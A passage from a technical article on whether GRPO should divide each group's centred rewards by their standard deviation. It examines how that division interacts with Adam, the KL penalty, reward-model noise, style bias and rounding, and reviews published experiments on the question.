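With centred-only advantages, prompt $x$ contributes a gradient $g_x$, and the batch's gradient is $\sum_x g_x$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation $s_x$ changes the batch's gradient to $\sum_x g_x/s_x$. This multiplies prompt A's contribution by 2.4 and prompt B's by 24, so B's contribution grows tenfold relative to A's.

Most language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If every reward becomes ten times larger, so does every gradient, but the steps stay about the same size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdamW therefore cancels a constant factor common to all prompts but does not change the prompts' relative weights.

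Suppose prompt A pushes some parameter by +1.0 and prompt B pushes it by −0.2, for a sum of +0.8. After dividing each push by its group's standard deviation, they are about +2.4 and −4.9, and the sum is about −2.4. Adam adjusts the size of that step, but the parameter still moves in the opposite direction.

### Pairs and outliers

In a group of two responses, the mean lies halfway between the scores, so each score is half the gap away from it. The standard deviation is also half the gap, so dividing by it gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* and leave out the division when they train on open-ended tasks.

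Averaged over many pairs, a response's advantage after division is the probability that it outscores another response from the policy, minus the probability that it scores lower. The division can therefore reverse the direction of training, even though it never changes a sign within a group. For example, a letter that beats 90% of the policy's other letters by 0.1 and loses to the remaining 10% by 3.0 has an average advantage of +0.8 after division, so training makes it more likely. With centring alone, its average advantage is about −0.1, so training makes it less likely.

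This reversal fades as groups grow. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups the standard deviation approaches a fixed value for a given prompt and current policy, so every response's centred advantage is divided by the same number.

Larger groups permit more extreme advantages, up to a limit. The advantages sum to zero, so if one response has advantage $a$, the other $G-1$ must sum to $-a$. Their squares then add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$, the value when all of them are equal. Since all the squares together make $G$,

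$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit on the size of a normalised advantage is 1.73 for groups of four, 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.94 for groups of 64. A response reaches it when all the others receive the same reward.

A single very low score can nearly erase the differences between the other responses' advantages. Suppose three good letters score 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, and a fourth stops mid-sentence and scores −6. The advantages are +0.61, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. If the three good letters were normalised as their own group, they would receive +1.22, 0 and −1.22. In the group of four, the best and worst of them differ by only 0.06, so the update almost entirely pushes the model away from the broken letter.

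The division also reduces the risk that this one prompt dominates the batch. Without it, the broken letter's advantage would be −6.08, about fifteen times the −0.4 of the worst condolence letter. After the division, the two advantages are −1.73 and −1.57. But dividing by 3.5 also shrinks the differences between the three good letters, which were already small.

### A weaker KL penalty where scores are close

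The division rescales the advantages but not the KL penalty, so here even a factor common to all prompts matters. If $s$ is the standard deviation for one prompt and stays fixed, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Multiplying the whole expression by $s$ does not change where its maximum is, and gives $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta s\,\mathrm{KL}$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore acts like changing the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta s$. The coefficient doubles for a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 and falls to a twentieth of $\beta$ for one with a standard deviation of 0.05.

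Suppose the reference model writes two letters equally often and their scores differ by 0.1, so that $s=0.05$. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04, which according to Vojnovic and Yun was also the default at the time in TRL, a widely used training library. With this $\beta$ and no division by $s$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring letter by $e^{0.1/0.04}=e^{2.5}$, or about 12. With the division, the exponent is $0.1/(0.04\times 0.05)=50$, so the policy multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

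This second figure is a local approximation. It shows how lopsided the balance is when training starts, but the policy never reaches that figure. One reason is that the standard deviation $s$ changes with the policy, and has fallen to 0.01 once the policy writes the better letter 99% of the time. Another is that GRPO's penalty, as Vojnovic and Yun show, has the same gradient as the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which rises steeply when the policy nearly stops writing something that the reference model would write.

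Their analysis makes it possible to calculate where the two letters would settle. Let $p$ be the probability of the better letter and $d$ the gap. In very large groups, and without clipping, the push from the advantages balances the penalty when

$$d\,p(1-p)=\beta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\ \text{ without the division},\qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)}=\beta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\ \text{ with it}.$$

The gap does not appear in the second equation. Solving both, and repeating the calculation for groups of eight, gives these odds in favour of the better letter:

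| | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred only, groups of 8 | 5 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| Centred only, very large groups | 5 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Divided, groups of 8 | 130 to 1 | 130 to 1 |
| Divided, very large groups | 2,500 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |

Small groups settle at lower odds because, once the better letter is very common, most groups contain only copies of it. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so only the penalty acts. Real training stops well before such a balance, and a real policy chooses among far more than two letters, but the table shows the direction of the effect. With the division, the policy ends up favouring the better letter as strongly when the preference for it is slight as when it is clear.

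Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, reach a similar conclusion for right-or-wrong rewards and an ordinary KL penalty. To leading order, the divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is $\mathrm{Var}[r]/(2\beta^2)$ with raw rewards, and $1/(2\beta^2)$ for every prompt with normalised ones. The expansion is accurate only for large $\beta$, so it supports the general pattern but not any particular number at $\beta = 0.04$.

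### The case for equalising prompts

The division is useful when score ranges differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. A language model that grades from 1 to 10 might give every short story between 6 and 8 and spread its grades for emails from 2 to 9. Without the division, emails would have much more influence on the policy, although the grades are no evidence that improving emails matters more.

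The argument is weaker for a Bradley–Terry reward model, where the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful. But if readers' tastes in poetry vary widely, even two very different poems may get close scores, and a policy trained on rewards that are centred but not divided would learn little from prompts that ask for poems. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these prompts the same weight as prompts on which readers agree.

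It also keeps learning from slowing down when scores are close. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. They prove that the time until the expected reward rises by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3},$$

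with other factors fixed. If every gap shrinks to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth, and the lower bound on the training time grows by a factor of about 4.6. The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, because the ranking does not determine how far apart the scores lie.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They derived a second reward model from it that ranked every pair identically but gave scores closer together, with a variance of 0.11. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked responses less accurately but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The policy improved much more slowly with the second reward model than with less accurate models, even when the original reward model judged the results. Across all the reward models, variance had a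 correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts).

Their training algorithm, RLOO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller gaps led directly to smaller updates. Dividing would exactly undo any compression that shrinks all the gaps for a prompt by the same factor. But if the scores shrink this way on every prompt, a higher learning rate or Adam does much the same, apart from the balance with the KL penalty. The division has its distinctive effect on prompts whose scores are closer together than those in the rest of the batch.

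Reward variance can also be low because the policy rarely writes anything better or worse than its usual response, and the division helps less with this. Take the case of a policy that chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by $d$, and picks the better one with probability $p$. In large groups, the average push toward the better response is $d\,p(1-p)$ before the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ after it. The push no longer depends on $d$, but it still approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

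Ge and colleagues give another reason to equalise, based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step may overshoot, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to curvature. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy, a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to its reward variance. Low-variance prompts therefore have low curvature and allow longer steps, which dividing by the standard deviation provides. If the gradients of different prompts do not interfere, dividing gives a better guarantee on convergence speed whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In their mathematics experiments, dividing gave higher accuracy than centring alone for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already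 solve most of its training problems.

This reasoning applies in part to learned scores. Multiplying all the scores for one prompt by ten makes both its gradient and its curvature ten times larger, so the ideal step, the gradient divided by the curvature, stays the same. This makes it hard to defend a step that depends on the arbitrary units of a judge's grades. However, Ge and colleagues leave extending their work from checkable answers to human feedback for the future.

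### Dr. GRPO's objection

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument against the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is low, so dividing by it gives that question more weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both this division and GRPO's division by response length.

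With right-or-wrong rewards, the bias is limited. Bay and Yearick show algebraically that a question's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards when GRPO divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation when GRPO does not. In a group of eight, a question with one correct answer gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split question with the division and 44% without it. Evenly split questions count most either way. Ge and colleagues calculate that the division can change the relative weight of two questions by at most a factor of 1.5 at this group size, since the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0.33 and 0.5.

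Learned scores have no such limit. The division changed the relative weight of prompts A and B by a factor of ten, and if the scores in the narrower group had been ten times closer together, the factor would have been a hundred. A low standard deviation on an open-ended task may mean that the reward model predicts people would hardly care which response they got, rather than that the prompt is very easy or very hard. A small update is appropriate in that case.

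The weights matter most when prompts conflict. Suppose that shorter answers are better for prompt A and longer ones for prompt B, and that the policy can't fully tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Centred-only training favours A, where 73% of people prefer the better response. Dividing by the standard deviation gives B equal weight, although almost half of people would prefer its worse response. The convergence argument rules out this conflict by assuming that prompts do not interfere, but Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts became increasingly coupled during training.

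The distortion of the KL penalty is also mainly a problem for learned rewards. Liu and colleagues note that training with a reward model usually keeps the penalty. They remove it when a program checks the answers, because the checker stays accurate however far the policy moves.

The objection to this division is stronger for a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model than for mathematics, because the division discards information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. The objection is weaker for judges whose grades don't mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. Even so, Weng, Hu and colleagues turned the division off when training on judge-given scores for writing and other open-ended tasks, citing Dr. GRPO (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026).

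### One divisor for the whole batch

A compromise is to centre each group separately but divide all of them by the same number. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages across an entire batch in this way. In the version that Ge and colleagues tested, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\text{group})}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all scores in the batch})}.$$

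If a batch contains only prompts A and B, the divisor is 0.29. The best response to A gets +1.72 and the best response to B gets +0.17, so the first advantage is still ten times the second. The scale of the advantages no longer depends on the reward model's units, which makes it easier to reuse a learning rate or KL coefficient with a different reward model.

Learned scores can differ arbitrarily in level between prompts. Centring removes these differences from the numerator, but they remain in this formula's divisor, which is the standard deviation of all the raw scores. If the reward model scored every response to B five points higher, the divisor would rise from 0.29 to 2.52, and all the advantages would shrink by a factor of almost nine. The scale of the advantages would also vary with the mix of prompts in each batch, and Ge and colleagues note that AdamW does not fully compensate for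 a factor that changes over time. Taking the standard deviation after centring each group's scores avoids this.

Ge and colleagues also propose keeping the per-prompt division but sampling each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation, estimated from earlier groups. Prompt A would appear ten times as often as prompt B, with updates of the same size, so in the long run their relative influence would be the same as in centred-only training. The method would also use less computation on prompts whose responses all score about the same.

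With per-prompt division, an outlier affects only the advantages in its own group, whereas with a shared divisor it affects every group in the batch. If the batch consists of the four condolence letters and the group with the broken letter, the standard deviation of the centred scores is 2.49. The condolence letters then get advantages of +0.12, +0.04, 0 and −0.16, while the broken letter gets −2.44. A larger batch reduces the outlier's effect on the divisor, but the broken letter's penalty remains about fifteen times that of the worst condolence letter.

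## How small, unreliable score gaps are magnified

Reward-model scores are estimates, so the gap between the scores of two condolence letters includes some error along with any difference in quality. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges both by the same factor. That factor is largest when the group's scores are close together, which is also when error tends to make up most of the gap.

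### Quality and noise in one group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as

$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Let $s^2$ be the variance of true quality among the policy's responses to a prompt, and $t^2$ the variance of the noise. If the noise is unrelated to quality, the scores have variance $s^2+t^2$. Group scaling brings this total to 1 for every prompt, and the share of it that is noise stays at

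$$\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}.$$

Suppose two prompts have noise of the same size, $t=0.1$. On one, the mixed prompt, the policy writes letters of very different quality, with $s=1$. On the other, the close prompt, its letters are almost equally good, with $s=0.05$.

| Variance | Mixed prompt | Close prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Centred only: quality | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Centred only: noise | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Centred only: total | 1.01 | 0.0125 |
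| After division: quality | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| After division: noise | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| After division: total | 1 | 1 |

The division increases the close prompt's noise variance 80-fold, from 0.01 to 0.80, but barely changes the mixed prompt's. It gives the close prompt's scores more weight without making them less accurate, since noise already made up 80% of their variance. In a batch of only these two prompts, noise accounts for 2% of the total variance with centring alone and 40% after the division.

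These figures describe large groups. In a small group, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, 10% of groups of four responses have a standard deviation below 0.38 times the true value, and another 10% have one above 1.25 times the true value. The same prompt can therefore get a multiplier three times as large in one step as in another, and the large multipliers go to groups whose scores happened to fall close together. With 64 responses, the corresponding range is only 0.88 to 1.10.

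Li and colleagues conclude that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered. They contrast this with mathematics, where a program marks answers right or wrong without noise, so all the variance comes from true differences. If eight answers are all correct, the program gives them equal rewards and GRPO sets their advantages to zero. A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so eight equally good letters still receive full-sized advantages that consist entirely of noise.

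*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) views the division more favourably, arguing that it lowers the variance of the gradient and steadies training because high-variance prompts contribute smaller advantages. This is right when the high variance comes from noise. Suppose the letters for some prompt have a true spread of 0.5, but the reward model is so unreliable there that $t=2$. In a batch with the mixed prompt, noise makes up 76% of the variance with centring alone and 48% after the division. The argument therefore depends on how much the noise differs between prompts. If the noise is about the same everywhere, a small spread is a sign that it dominates, and the division gives it more influence.

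The little theory available suggests that noise shrinks on near-ties, but more slowly than the gaps do. Sun and colleagues bound the error in an estimated gap when a neural network learns scores from comparisons. Up to constants, the bound is about 7.5 times tighter for a true gap of 0.05 than for one of 3.0. The gap is 60 times smaller, so the relative error can still be much larger.

Near-ties also make poor training data for the reward model. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often the closer two responses are in quality. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and quality is normally distributed, they calculate that annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when the spread of quality is 1, but only about 51% when it is 0.05. Labels in the second case are close to random, so the reward model learns very little from any one of them about which letter is better.

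### The size of a mistake

Group scaling keeps the order of the scores, so it does not cause ranking errors. Suppose one letter is truly better than another by 0.05, and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with $t=0.1$. The difference between the two noise terms then has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt2\approx0.14$. The chance that the worse letter gets the higher score is

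$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.1\sqrt2}\right)\approx 36\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The chance of a wrong order falls to 24% for a true gap of 0.1, to 8% for 0.2 and to about 1 in 5,000 for 0.5. All these figures are the same with and without the division.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the step that follows a ranking mistake. In a group of two responses with a true gap of 0.05, ranking them in the wrong order produces centred advantages of about ±0.05 on average. A pair with a true gap of 1.0, which the reward model almost always ranks correctly, produces about ±0.5. After the division, both pairs get ±1, so the mistake carries as much weight as the clear, correct ranking, up from about a tenth as much.

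Despite this random noise, the average update still favours the better letter. That letter wins 64% of the time, which gives it an average advantage of +0.28 after the division, so over enough groups the policy would learn to favour it. A fixed divisor would be harmless if the close prompt were the only one, because it scales the useful and random parts of the update equally. But all prompts update the same parameters, so the enlarged random updates from close prompts interfere with the more reliable updates from other prompts.

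### A lower bound from agent training

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related result about the gradient. Their subject is agents, language models that act over several steps, and their tasks include box-pushing puzzles, web shopping, mathematics and programming. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient that GRPO estimates from $K$ responses to one prompt, and $g$ its expected value. In the notation used here, they show that

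$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2 .$$

The middle fraction is the noise share, which is 0.80 for the close prompt and 0.01 for the mixed one. All else equal, the smallest possible error in the gradient is therefore about 80 times as large for the close prompt as for the mixed one. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this error, but only in proportion to their number.

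The proof assumes that the policy samples responses independently, and that the mean and standard deviation are the policy's exact values rather than estimates from a group. It also assumes that the noise averages zero for each response and has the same variance for all responses to a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the bound as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance. But that variance, $s^2+t^2$, includes the noise, so the fraction can't exceed 1, and the growth levels off once nearly all the variance is noise.

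The assumption about noise fits an environment where the same action can have different results, as in one of the paper's tasks, where an agent crosses a frozen lake and 2% of its moves go astray. But a network that outputs a single score normally gives the same text the same score every time. Its error on a given response then has no variance, so $t^2$ in the proposition is zero, and so is the bound. Such a reward model can still be badly wrong, but its errors do not average out in the way the proposition assumes.

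Leaving small gaps small can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients during training. The part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output, was about the same in all six groups. These two terms therefore had most of the influence on prompts with close scores. They attribute "template collapse" to this effect, in which an agent's reasoning stays varied in its wording but hardly depends on the problem.

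Magnification can be dangerous even when scores are accurate. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), another agent study, examines long tasks with rare successes, where the agent also earns a very small auxiliary reward. When every attempt in a group fails, they all receive the same main reward, so only the auxiliary reward varies. Even if it differs by at most 0.01 between attempts, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of about 1. In these experiments, the use of this division was enough to separate catastrophic runs from benign ones. The paper presents this as a limit to Ge and colleagues' defence of the division, which argued that low-variance prompts can safely take longer steps.

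### Errors that repeat

A scalar reward model's errors depend on features of the text. If longer letters tended to win in the training comparisons, the model may score longer letters higher even when the extra length adds nothing. The same can happen with bulleted lists or an effusive tone. This bias seldom matters when one letter is clearly better than another, but it can easily decide a near-tie.

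Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any letter with a bulleted list, half of the policy's letters have one, and lists don't affect true quality. With centring alone, a list raises a letter's advantage by 0.1 on both prompts. After division by the standard deviation, the increase is still 0.10 on the mixed prompt. On the close prompt, if the list is the only source of error, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the increase is 1.41. The pressure to write lists is therefore about fourteen times as strong on the close prompt, where the letters are almost equally good.

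That pressure points the same way in every group, so it adds up. *RAGEN-2* includes a simple result for the opposite case. If each gradient step is independent random noise with mean zero, the expected squared distance from the starting point after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\eta^2\,T\,v,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v$ the average squared size of the noise. The distance therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred random steps of equal length leave the parameters about 10 step lengths from where they began, while a hundred steps in the same direction take them 100 step lengths away. Random drift is not harmless, since an 80-fold increase in $v$ makes it about nine times as large. But a consistent bias soon outruns it, and sampling more responses only measures the bias more precisely.

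RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, shows how much style can affect a score. It pairs a correct answer with a subtly flawed one and presents both in plainer and more elaborate styles. In the easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the flawed answer does. In the results that Weng and colleagues list, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series chose the correct answer in 97.0% of easy comparisons and 86.5% of hard ones. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, dropped from 85.7% to 69.5%. Style may well have more influence on which of two equally good letters scores higher, because there is no such flaw to tell them apart.

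### Grades that change on a second reading

A language model judge usually samples its assessment, so it can give the same response different grades. Weng and colleagues tested this by fixing 16 responses to each of 100 instruction-following prompts and scoring every group ten times, using a judge's grades for specific criteria and for overall quality. The sign of a response's advantage changed between scorings 18.6% of the time. In those cases, training would have made the same response more likely after one scoring and less likely after another.

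Adding programs that checked requirements such as length and mandatory phrases lowered the figure to 11.8%. The top-scoring response met every checkable requirement in 69.5% of the scorings with these programs and 48.0% without them. Weng and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts where some responses met more of these requirements than others. Sign changes may be more common when the responses are almost equally good, because scoring errors can more easily reverse a small true difference.

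Averaging several independent grades of each response reduces random errors like these. With ten grades per response, the noise variance on the close prompt would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, and its share of the total variance from 80% to 29%. This would require ten times as many grades, and it would not correct a consistent bias, such as a judge's tendency to overrate lists.

Coarse grades cause a different problem. Suppose a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, and eight equally good letters receive seven 7s and one 8. After normalisation, the letter with the 8 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. An advantage of +2.65 is the largest possible in a group of eight, yet here it comes from a one-point gap, the smallest the scale allows. If the judge gave the 8 to a different letter on a second reading, that letter would get the +2.65 instead.

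### Rounding

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring values in this format are 0.031 apart. If a reward model outputs its scores in bfloat16, four letters that should score 6.52, 6.51, 6.50 and 6.49 instead score 6.53, 6.50, 6.50 and 6.50, rounded to two decimal places.

| Exact score | Advantage after division | Score in bfloat16 | Advantage after division |
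|---|---|---|---|
| 6.52 | +1.34 | 6.531 | +1.73 |
| 6.51 | +0.45 | 6.500 | −0.58 |
| 6.50 | −0.45 | 6.500 | −0.58 |
| 6.49 | −1.34 | 6.500 | −0.58 |

Rounding has changed the sign of the second letter's advantage and erased the differences among the three lower letters. With centring alone, rounding would have changed any letter's advantage by at most about 0.013.

The spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values depends on the level of the scores, which preference data don't determine. It is about 0.004 for scores between 0.5 and 1, and 0.125 for scores between 16 and 32. In exact arithmetic, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, but in bfloat16 it can change which letters tie.

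Rounding is usually the smallest of these errors. At a spacing of 0.031, it adds less than 1% to the variance on the close prompt. It becomes important when scores are high or differ by only a few hundredths. Computing the reward model's final layer in 32-bit numbers avoids most of the rounding in that layer, but not in the rest of the network.

### How reward models score equally good answers

Most tests of reward models check whether the better of two responses gets the higher score, and reveal little about how models score equally good responses. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, using 102 prompts with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if that margin is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring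 correct answers.

| Reward model or judge | Ties | All six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best average among the models Malik and colleagues tested, and scored 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones. But several models with lower averages did better on Ties. A reward model that is good at finding the better answer may therefore still score equally good answers too far apart.

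The grading criteria also affect the score. Weng and colleagues' judge scored 91.8 on Ties when it applied criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each prompt. When an open-weight model wrote the criteria instead, the score fell to 80.9, the largest drop on any of the six subsets. Combining the GPT-5 criteria with a separate grade for overall quality gave a score of 97.3.

Even a perfect result on Ties gives limited protection under group scaling. Malik and colleagues reason that a larger margin to incorrect answers will make training push harder towards correctness than towards a particular correct answer. That holds while the group contains an incorrect answer such as "brown", which brings the correct answers' advantages close together, as the letter that stopped mid-sentence did for the other responses in its group. Once the policy has learned to avoid "brown", a group of "red", "green" and "blue"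 with scores of 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 gets the full advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Neither benchmark measures $t$ in the units of the Bradley–Terry model, so the value of 0.1 in the calculations is only an illustration. A developer could estimate the noise of a sampled judge by grading the same responses repeatedly. This doesn't work for a scalar reward model, because it makes the same errors each time, so people would have to compare many pairs of responses with close scores instead.

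### Why close groups become more common

The rainbow example also shows why the problem may grow during training. As a policy learns from its rewards, it gradually stops writing the low-scoring responses that supplied much of the spread. For instance, if a policy chooses between two letters and writes both equally often, the spread is half the gap in their quality. Once it writes the better one 99% of the time, the spread falls to about a tenth of the gap.

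If the noise stays at 0.1 while the true spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the noise share rises only from 1% to 4%. It reaches 20% at a spread of 0.2, 50% at 0.1 and 80% at 0.05. Most of the increase therefore comes late, after the policy has learned the easy distinctions.

Whether the noise stays constant depends on its source. If the policy writes the same letter eight times, a scalar reward model gives all eight copies the same score, so its errors cancel out of the advantage. A sampled judge can give the copies different grades, which leaves random noise in the advantage even though the letters are identical.

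A trained policy seems to keep varying its words more than its ideas. Li and colleagues used GRPO with a learned reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts. On NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's answers to the same prompt are, the average number of answers with distinct meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the measure of distinct four-word sequences barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the wording became slightly more varied. A reward model is then often scoring different phrasings of the same idea, so its response to style can easily determine how they rank.

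Weng and colleagues write that responses to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training progresses. They offer this as their reason for gradually reducing the weight of the judge's overall grade to zero over 800 steps, not as a measured result. In agent training, Wang and colleagues monitored the reward variance directly and stopped a run if it stayed below 10% of its initial level for five consecutive iterations. At that threshold, the standard deviation is about a third of its starting value, so dividing by it magnifies any remaining error about three times as much as at the start.

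## Training without the division, and filtering groups with close scores

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of group scaling with a learned reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model, scored them. One run used standard GRPO and another used centred-only advantages.

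| | Untrained | With division | Centred only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | 31.9 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| AlpacaEval, plain win rate (%) | 32.6 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (%) | 7.1 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

In both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge (here GPT-4o) chooses between the model's response and one from a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers, and the Arena-Hard score corrects for length and formatting.

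Dropping the division improved every measure, but the gains in quality were small compared with those from training itself. On creative writing, GRPO with the division raised the win rate by 54 points, and leaving it out added seven more. The effect on variety was proportionally smaller. Training reduced the number of distinct answers per prompt by 3.20 with the division and by 3.00 without it, so the division accounts for about 6% of the loss.

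The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper's error intervals for creative writing overlap slightly, running from 57.6 to 65.6 with the division and from 64.6 to 70.8 without it. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 3.8 points. If each of its 805 prompts were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Neither calculation accounts for variation between repeated training runs, and Li and colleagues trained one model per method.

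### What the comparison isolates

Several side effects of the division probably mattered little or not at all. Li and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty probably mattered little. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel any scaling factor common to all prompts. The main remaining difference is how much weight each prompt received.

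Two explanations remain. Li and colleagues favour the view that the division enlarges noisy gaps between responses of similar quality. But centred-only training also gives more weight to prompts with large, real gaps, which could help even if every score were exact. Adding noise of known size to the scores would test this, because the benefit of dropping the division should grow with the noise if their explanation is right. The paper reports no such experiment.

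Its mathematics runs are also inconclusive. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards of 0 or 1 from an answer checker. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, accuracy was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases. Li and colleagues attribute the null result to the absence of noise. However, with eight right-or-wrong answers per group, the division can change the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.5, so a large effect was unlikely even if the checker had made mistakes. The runs also had no KL penalty, which the division could otherwise have distorted.

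### Adding a reward for variety

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two rewards that combine quality and diversity. In the "partition" version, a classifier judges whether each pair of responses in the group says essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and the reward is the quality score multiplied by this share (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1). The "4-gram" version replaces the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group.

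| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × 4-gram | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × 4-gram | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × partition | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × partition | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Dropping the division lowered the creative writing score by 0.9 points with the partition reward, well within the error interval. Every other figure rose. The length-controlled win rate rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points with all three rewards. That consistency is better evidence than any single comparison, although all three share the same prompts, reward model, starting policy and judge.

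Removing the division increased variety a lot with the partition reward, which rewards variety, but had little effect with the plain quality score, which doesn't take variety into account. Training with the partition reward and no division brought the number of distinct answers to 5.49, slightly above the untrained model's 5.28.

The table also helps explain the paper's headline result, that this last version (named Darling) has a length-controlled win rate 6.4 points higher than standard GRPO. Dropping the division alone raises the win rate by 3.8 points, and adding the partition reward alone raises it by 2.9. More than half of Darling's gain therefore comes from dropping the division, not from rewarding diversity. Li and colleagues did not repeat this ablation on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the effect of the division at that size is unknown.

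### Judge-given scores

Weng and colleagues made a similar comparison with scores from a language model judge. Their reward, which lies between 0 and 1, averages up to three parts: the judge's verdicts on a list of criteria for the prompt, its grade for overall quality, and the share of program-checked requirements that the response meets. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's.

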